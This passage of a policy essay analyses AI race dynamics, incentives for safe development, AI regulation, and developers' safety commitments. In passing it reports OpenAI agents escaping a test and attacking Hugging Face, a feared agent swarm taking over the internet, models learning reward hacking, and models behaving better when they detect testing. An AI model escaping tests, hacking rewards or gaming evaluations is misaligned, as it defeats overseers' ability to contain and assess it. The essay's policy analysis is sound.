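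If *s* is the speed of an unsafe team, the group does better with safety whenever the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at speed 1.5. But teams move towards safety on their own only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% at the same speed. At that second threshold, safe and unsafe teams do equally well if they are equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe team's results against the two rivals add up to 50 + 0 = 50, while an unsafe team's add up to 150 + 75 = 225, multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. The totals are equal when that chance is 50/225, or about 22%, which means a risk of about 78%.

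In the model, between 33% and 78%, each team gains by developing unsafely, but the group is worse off. Above 78%, fear of disaster is enough to make teams careful. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone because the extra speed is worth more than the risk.

Han and colleagues also tried a strategy that starts out safe and then copies whatever the rival did last. This often produces cooperation in repeated games, but here it made no difference. The unsafe rival takes the lead in the opening round, and copying it afterwards doesn't close the gap. So repeated dealings seem unlikely to make companies act safely when the race is short and the prize is very large.

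**Punishing unsafe teams.** In the next version of the model, some safe teams slow down an unsafe rival and lose some of their own speed. In practice they might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate. Punishment reduces unsafe behaviour over much of the middle range, even when it is inefficient. If safe punishers lose as much speed as they take away, and punish harshly enough to stop the rival altogether, they have the advantage over unsafe teams throughout that range. However, when the two meet, neither ever finishes. If punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, safe teams displace unsafe ones even below 33%, where this counts as lost innovation in the model.

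**Rewarding safe teams.** Here some safe teams speed up other safe teams, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, which again slows their own progress. This helps only if the speed the recipient gains, *g*, is greater than the speed the giver loses, *k*. Rewarders have an advantage over unsafe teams once the risk is above 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s). With a gain of 3 and a loss of 1.5, that threshold is 44%, compared with 78% for safe teams without rewards. With these values and a risk of 75%, rewards led to less unsafe behaviour than punishment did.

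In the middle range, rewards beat punishment only when they were both large and efficient. Otherwise, punishment did at least as well. Rewards also suffer from free riding, since a safe team does best by accepting help and giving none. Teams that give rewards therefore stay rare, though even a few help safe teams replace unsafe ones. The main advantage of rewards is that they do not hold back innovation when the risk is low.

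Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment may work better once the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. This is probably the best formal argument for encouraging developers first, but it depends on the odd assumption that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk.

Suppose the risk is 20%. Two unsafe teams then expect 60 each per round, or 120 together, while two safe teams expect 100 together, so speed is better in the model. If a disaster also harmed bystanders by as much as the whole prize is worth, the expected damage would be 30 per round. That would reduce the unsafe teams' total to 90, making safety better even at a risk that counts as acceptable in the model. For technologies that can badly hurt outsiders, the danger of over-regulation is smaller than the paper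 suggests.

The rewards in the model also come from competitors, who fall behind when they give them. A government or a chip maker is not in the race, so it could reward a careful developer without falling behind, which would make free riding less of a problem.

### Encouragement in practice

The easiest way to encourage safe practice is to share what works. Anthropic's account of how faulty training environments taught a model to chase rewards gives other developers something specific to look for in their own environments. A smaller company could build on OpenAI's published proposals on safety cases instead of starting from nothing. Much of this sharing needs no agreement between rivals, so it raises fewer antitrust worries than a joint slowdown would.

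Some kinds of sharing may do harm. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's counterintuitive result that, in a model of an AI race, sharing information between teams can increase the danger. A team that learns a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Companies should therefore share a method for catching reward hacking more freely than news of how far ahead they are. The two are sometimes hard to separate, because rivals who read a detailed report on a dangerous ability also learn that somebody has achieved it.

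Industry bodies give companies a regular place to share safety work. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, develops joint safety policies and recommendations for its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. Such bodies can spread a norm among managers as well as researchers, which partly addresses the worry that Baum's methods reach only individuals. It is less clear whether they can discipline members that ignore the norm, and industry associations elsewhere have a mixed record.

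Certification helps customers who cannot judge safety for themselves. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers cannot directly evaluate aviation software, and that complex AI models are no easier to evaluate. With a certificate, a careful company can show a bank or a hospital that it meets some standard, and perhaps win the contract. In Askell and colleagues' game-theoretic model, this raises the payoff from being careful.

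How much a certificate encourages safe practice depends on how hard it is to get. If almost any company can pass, customers learn little from the certificate and it changes little. If the standard is very demanding, a company that is far behind may not bother to try. Offering several grades would partly solve this, because each company would have a next step within reach. Customers who want to know whether particular safeguards work would also need an audit, since the existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how a company manages AI.

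Insurers can encourage safe practice by charging careful developers less. Suppose a developer pays $40 million a year for $1 billion of cover, and the insurer offers a 25% discount for good monitoring. The developer would save $10 million a year, which would pay for any monitoring that costs less. It wouldn't pay for a measure that adds 20% to a leading developer's computing bill, as Constantin estimated OpenAI's new monitoring does. A discount can't exceed the premium, which reflects only the losses the insurer has agreed to cover.

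Early access to computing hardware might be a stronger reward, because it gives a developer the speed it would otherwise gain by cutting corners. It resembles the rewards in Han's model, except that the giver need not be a competitor. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, could in principle supply careful developers first, but it would need a good way to tell which developers were careful and a reason to make its other customers wait.

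### When safety is expensive

The main objection is that encouragement works only where safety requires little sacrifice. A developer will accept a certificate, a discount or public praise for taking easy precautions, but if caution means losing the lead in a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, none of these comes close to making up for it. The table shows how an incentive can be too small to matter. Cutting the payoff for being the only careless company from 8 to 7 would change nothing, because a careful company would still get at most 6.

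Defenders can reply that many safety measures require only a small sacrifice compared with what is at stake, as when Anthropic lost three days of training. Companies often fail to act because they don't know about a fault, and in those cases they need information more than a fine. Outsiders can also make expensive measures cheaper. If five companies equally split the $50 million needed to develop a monitoring tool, each pays $10 million, and a measure that looked too expensive for a single company may become routine across the group.

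They can also argue that encouragement makes later rules work better, since the developer's own staff have to carry them out. Baum recommended either using intrinsic measures alone or combining them with extrinsic ones, and thought that strong norms might persuade some AI experts to give up higher salaries and work for the government, where they would be useful to regulators.

This is a good reply for routine safety work, such as checking training data or reporting a near miss. It is much weaker for a pause of many months, where the main loss is the developer's lead and sharing the cost of tools makes little difference. Anyone who says that encouragement prepares the way for rules also concedes that rules may be necessary.

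The weakest part of the case is the idea that encouragement has to come first. Norms can take years to form, and new models now arrive weeks apart. Lawmakers can also act before people become considerate, as they did with dog owners. Han and colleagues recommend starting with rewards, but only while the level of risk is unclear, and OpenAI has already concluded that its model Astra reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. For that danger at least, governments seem to have little to gain by waiting.

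## The case that competition makes rules for everyone necessary

A developer may want to be careful and know how to be, but still cut corners because it expects a rival to. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026).

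The third camp concludes that only a legal duty on every developer can free them from this competitive pressure. The mathematical version of the argument was made before OpenAI was founded.

### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without a disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%.

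A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI first, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The paper calls *e* enmity, meaning how much a team dislikes losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and one leads by *d*. The leader chooses safety *s*. The rival can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is worth almost s − d. It will accept defeat as long as

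s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore sustain safety of at most d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, it can sustain safety of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. At that level of safety, the rival expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader tried safety of 0.6 instead, the rival would expect 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With the same lead and an *e* of 1, the leader can sustain safety of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

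Every team in this model counts a disaster as the worst possible result, even when a rival causes it, and they race anyway. In that respect, the model is a better argument for rules than Han and colleagues' model, where a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk.

More teams usually make things worse, and so does more information. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with *e* = 1 whose abilities can range from 0 to 2.

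| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, the best two are likely to be closer in ability than with fewer teams, so the leader has less room to slow down for safety. Information about rivals does harm because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to gamble. But adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own ability and ability counts for much more than risk-taking, because a strong team that has no need to gamble is then more likely to win.

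Armstrong and colleagues note that the secrecy needed to keep teams ignorant also makes it harder for them to build trust and reach agreements.

The model applies to real companies only to the extent that its assumptions hold. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, every precaution slows a team down, and only the winner's AI can do harm. But real developers can sell a good product six months late, and some precautions make the product better. The teams in the model also cannot make a binding agreement, which is the assumption a law would change.

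Suppose the model includes a legal minimum safety level of 0.7 for every team. In the first example, the leader can now choose almost 0.9, because a rival at the minimum still can't catch up, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to about 10%. If only the leader promises to stay at 0.7, the rival overtakes with safety just under 0.5. That is still a little safer than no promise, but the leader's expected result falls from 0.4 to about 0.25, so it has a strong reason not to promise. If a third team were level with the second, those two would cut safety to almost nothing as they raced each other.

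This calculation assumes that an inspector can measure safety and that nobody can evade the minimum. Neither is true of AI yet.

### The weakest project

In practice, a developer can cause a disaster without winning a race. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 98% chance of being safe. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.98^10, or about 82%. To raise that to 98%, each project would need about a 99.8% chance of being safe.

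Improving most of the projects may not help much. If nine of ten projects are 99.9% safe and the tenth is 80% safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 79%, which is lower than before. Certificates, shared research and public praise mostly reach developers that are already interested in safety. A rule with penalties also reaches a developer that isn't interested, and by this arithmetic that developer may account for most of the danger.

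Real developers copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so their chances of failure are not independent. If all ten relied on the same safeguard, they would tend to succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one failure would then be lower than 18%, but a failure would be more likely to involve several developers. A law that made everyone use the same safeguard could have this effect too, which is a reason to require results rather than particular methods.

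### What investors reward

Developers also compete for money. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which only big technology companies and large investors can supply. These backers expect a return, and if a developer keeps turning down profitable releases, they can fund a rival, and its researchers can move there. On this view, the founders' aims hardly matter, because after several rounds of fundraising, only companies that behave as if they want profit above all will be left at the frontier.

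The usual example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and the staff. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days, even though the board had the legal authority to dismiss him. The board had complained about Altman's candour rather than about a dangerous model, so the episode is better evidence of investors' power than of how they would react to a safety decision.

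People who accept this argument expect a company to keep its internal rules only while doing so requires little sacrifice. They also think legislators should treat policy advice from developers as ordinary lobbying.

Anthropic is evidence against the strong version of the argument. Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, describes it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. A company known for caution therefore took the lead without losing its investors. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and in November 2026 he revealed that it had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But he also concedes that leading by example works better for the company in front. Investors may tolerate a delay at a profitable leader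 but not at a company in third place.

The argument also implies that developers will oppose binding rules. That was largely true in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, but it is less true now.

### What insiders asked for in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* contains the full text and 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing development.

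The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This helped the letter attract people with different views of the danger. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, thought the letter played down the danger. Soares argued that somebody would close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

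About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of the combined staff of Google's AI teams, based on employee numbers on LinkedIn. So the letter is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of most employees' views. Still, the signatories feel the competitive pressure at work, and many own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the mood as agreement that a slowdown may be needed and that no company can risk starting one alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a little more hopeful. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", but he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers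 had shared safety standards.

Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown on September 12 and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had begun to speed up building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

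He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
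- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone, but the other steps need governments. Competition law may even forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down, which is why Amodei wanted an exemption. This is a difficulty for people who think developers can solve the problem among themselves, because even developers who all trusted each other might need the state's permission to make such an agreement.

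Amodei had already gone further in a January 2026 essay, writing that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation". Lockwood quotes this passage.

### Making outside checks compulsory

Most proposals for such legislation would require an outside examination before release. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to airplanes, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed badly. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would assess the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would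 also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

The argument for compulsory checks is that they spread the burden of caution across all companies. At present, a company that suspects its model is dangerous has to decide alone whether to delay, and it loses ground to its rivals if it does. Under a compulsory check, any company with weak evidence of safety has to wait. The check also makes a rival's promise to be careful easier to believe, and Askell and colleagues found that companies need this kind of trust before they cooperate.

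The checks would also give developers a commercial reason to pay for safety research, because better evidence would let them release a model sooner. Supporters point out that regulators first set standards for aviation, medicine and nuclear power before those fields had a mature science of safety, and that the standards helped that science develop.

That may be too optimistic about AI. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which an aircraft cannot do. A standard that no developer could meet would amount to a ban, so whoever sets the standard would have to find a lower level that still requires some developers to change. They would have little evidence to go on.

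Checks before release also come too late for harm that begins during training or internal use, as METR warned in 2025. This is probably why Amodei asked for more than such checks in November 2026. He listed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

### The rules that exist

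California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

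New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, and Anthropic supported all three.

The Californian and New York laws largely enforce rules that the developers wrote themselves. This is still an advance, because breaking a safety framework used to be no offence in itself. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaching the Californian law, SB 53. But a company can obey the law and still release a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous, as long as its framework allows it. Such a law may also encourage vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. Some frameworks let the developer relax its safeguards if rivals have released similarly risky models, and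 a law that holds the company to its framework still allows this. A developer in California can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Even the legislators behind these laws seem to think them insufficient. On September 4, 2026, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI published a letter urging the developers to slow down together (New York State Assembly, 2026). They called such coordinated efforts "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

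The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the company in the Californian example, and it can order a model off the European market. Most developers show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under that code they again write their own frameworks, but here the Commission can judge a framework inadequate.

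Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The rules deal mostly with a model's output, including banned political content. They do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they do little about dangers inside the laboratory.

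The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care") and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). House Speaker Mike Johnson was at the White House that day for the signing of the accord and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

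Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also tried to pass an AI safety bill. The Senate can approve a bill quickly if nobody objects, but a Republican objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner would keep trying. His chances may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) predicts that the White House will resist them, and Trump could veto a bill. Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

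### Objections and replies

Part of that reception comes from a suspicion that the rules would suit Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Audits are also much harder on small companies. A $20 million audit would cost a company earning $50 billion a year 0.04% of its revenue, but it would cost one earning $100 million 20%.

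Supporters reply that the rules should cover only the largest developers. One version would start with the ten or twelve that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development. This protects start-ups, but it doesn't stop rules from favouring one large developer over another. If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf accepts that a race to the bottom is real but objects to the industry setting its own pace. A proposal can serve Anthropic's interests and still be right, but the best response to these concerns is probably for someone other than the developers to set the standards, and to compare private auditors' findings with those of government institutes.

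Defenders of self-policing also worry that laws go out of date too quickly, and Amodei used to agree. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough to regulate. Yet in the same essay he complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators still assume that most of them won't work. AI rules could also end up relying on outdated assumptions.

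Thresholds also become outdated. A threshold of 10^26 calculations covers the largest models of 2025, but as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Legislators can partly address this by letting an agency change the tests and thresholds, but that gives the agency more discretion. Amodei himself wants safeguards against political favouritism in how the government uses its power to block models.

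Foreign rivals are a more serious problem, because US law does not bind Chinese companies. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly for this reason, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Warner argued in September that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

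The race model partly supports Warner. A careful team can use its lead to work on safety, so a country that is well ahead can adopt rules that slow its companies somewhat without falling behind. It has very little room to do this if the countries are almost level. A national law would end the race between companies inside the country, which matters if a developer's closest rivals are there. It can also reach foreign companies that want to sell in a large market, as the European law does.

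The difficulty with slowing AI development worldwide is verifying that everyone complies. In November 2025 MIRI researchers proposed a treaty that would forbid anyone to gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth, outside monitored sites. That same year Prime Intellect trained a medium-sized model partly on consumer graphics cards in many places, connected over the internet. Inspectors would struggle to find such cards. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but letting each other's inspectors into a data centre would be a much bigger step.

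## Whether developers keep safety promises that cost them something

The race model and the argument about investors both imply that a developer will keep a safety promise while that requires little sacrifice and drop it once a rival gets close. Developers have made enough public promises for outsiders to check this. Researchers have scored them in three large exercises, and in several recent episodes, keeping a promise would have meant delaying a product or making it worse.

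### The White House promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rated all 16 companies that signed the commitments. The eight commitments were vague, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

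| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
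| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

(The printed score for Adobe is 37%, but the paper's averages only work if it was 50%.)

The average score was 53%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the best scores went to companies that had to change very little because they had promised to do roughly what they already did.

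Scores also varied by commitment. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. The lowest average, about 17%, was for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

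All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. This fits the suspicion that companies keep the promises that help their business. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, perhaps partly because publishing security details may help thieves. That doesn't fully excuse them, because each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company.

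These scores cover conduct from before most of the current safety frameworks existed, and before any of these companies had a model that it considered able to break into well-protected systems by itself.

### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

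They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best real company on every criterion. If one company scored 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 50%, their averages would be 42.5% and 30%. The peer ceiling would be 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%. For the 12 real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score.

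| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Every practice in the ceiling is one that some company has already written down, which is a good answer to the complaint that the raters ask for the impossible. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries instead of waiting for new science. The median score for having a senior risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

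Still, the ceiling may make improvement look easier than it is. Each company probably chose the promises it found easiest to make, and no company has tried to keep them all at once.

When promises require a sacrifice, their wording matters more than how many are broken. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company can hardly break a promise to consider something, so counting broken promises would favour the companies that had promised least.

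### Whether grades change conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. An A is worth 4 points and an F none.

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Points, July 2026 |
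|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions of the index, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Small changes mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and its grade appears as a C+ in one place in the index's text. Between editions, the institute also added two indicators, on military work and on serious incidents, and one expert joined the panel. Still, one would expect better overall results if bad grades made companies safer.

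Meta is the best evidence that grades change how developers behave. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. However, deadlines under American and European law were approaching, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks, so it is hard to separate the effect of a grade from the effect of a deadline. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, reacted differently to being graded and for the first time did not return the institute's questionnaire.

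The grades also did not hold companies to their most expensive promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had the four best grades, yet all of them had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Bad publicity may still work slowly, by putting off people a company hopes to hire, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to ratings when hiring or relations with regulators are at stake. I would not count on bad publicity to change decisions worth billions of dollars.

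All three exercises mostly measure what companies publish. The institute concedes that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one and has to assume official reports are true. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to June 3. The following month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

The scores also depend on what the raters chose to count. A company gets credit in the index for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone could reject that statement and still run a careful laboratory. Stelling and colleagues took their standard from nuclear power and aviation, so a company that thinks AI needs different methods will score badly even if it is right.

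Anthropic still came first or second in all three exercises, so its high position doesn't depend on one group's choice of criteria. However, it could have ranked high because it publishes a lot, which all three exercises reward.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals have released, or may release, similarly risky models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation GovAI, found explicit or implied versions in at least six of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

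The clauses differed. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer had a highly capable model without comparable protection, as long as lowering them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's clause at the time also covered a rival that was about to pass a danger threshold, and Anthropic promised to press the US government to step in. Meta treated a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so a model might not count if the same disaster was already possible by other means.

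These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already download a model that helps them break into computers, a second company's strict safeguards will stop few of them, and that company will still lose time and customers. This argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse.

A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release is often hard to use responsibly. The developer has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to judge even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. A developer that wants to release a product also has a reason to overestimate how capable its rival's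 model is and to underestimate its rival's safeguards.

Some harms also grow with the number of users. Suppose a rival with 10 million users drops a safeguard against dangerous medical advice, and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, come to harm as a result. If a company with 500 million users then does the same, it harms another 5,000 people at the same rate, even though it could truthfully say that its model was no worse than its rival's.

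Small increases in risk can add up. If developers dismiss a 5% increase as too small to matter, and do this ten times, the risk ends up about 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Standards could also fall suddenly if one careless release let several companies at once use the clauses that allow them to weaken their safety measures. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

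A better defence of these clauses is that they might discourage companies from being the first to cut corners, because a company that knows its rivals will follow has less to gain. This resembles the strategy of copying a rival's last move in Han and colleagues' model, which made no difference there because the careless team had already taken the lead. The deterrent also works only if a company cares what its rivals do, and one that is willing to be reckless may not.

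### How the frameworks have changed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise of this kind, a commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts how Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the decision. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

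Karnofsky makes a serious point that a promise too hard to keep can corrupt the tests meant to trigger it, and that a weaker promise with honestly run tests may be safer. But accepting this point means accepting most of what the third camp argues, because the company with the best safety grades concluded that it could not rely on itself to stop alone, even after promising to.

The experts who graded Anthropic for the index disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. The panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with a named officer responsible for it and outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The commitments Anthropic kept are less demanding than the one it gave up, but they make its conduct easier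 to check.

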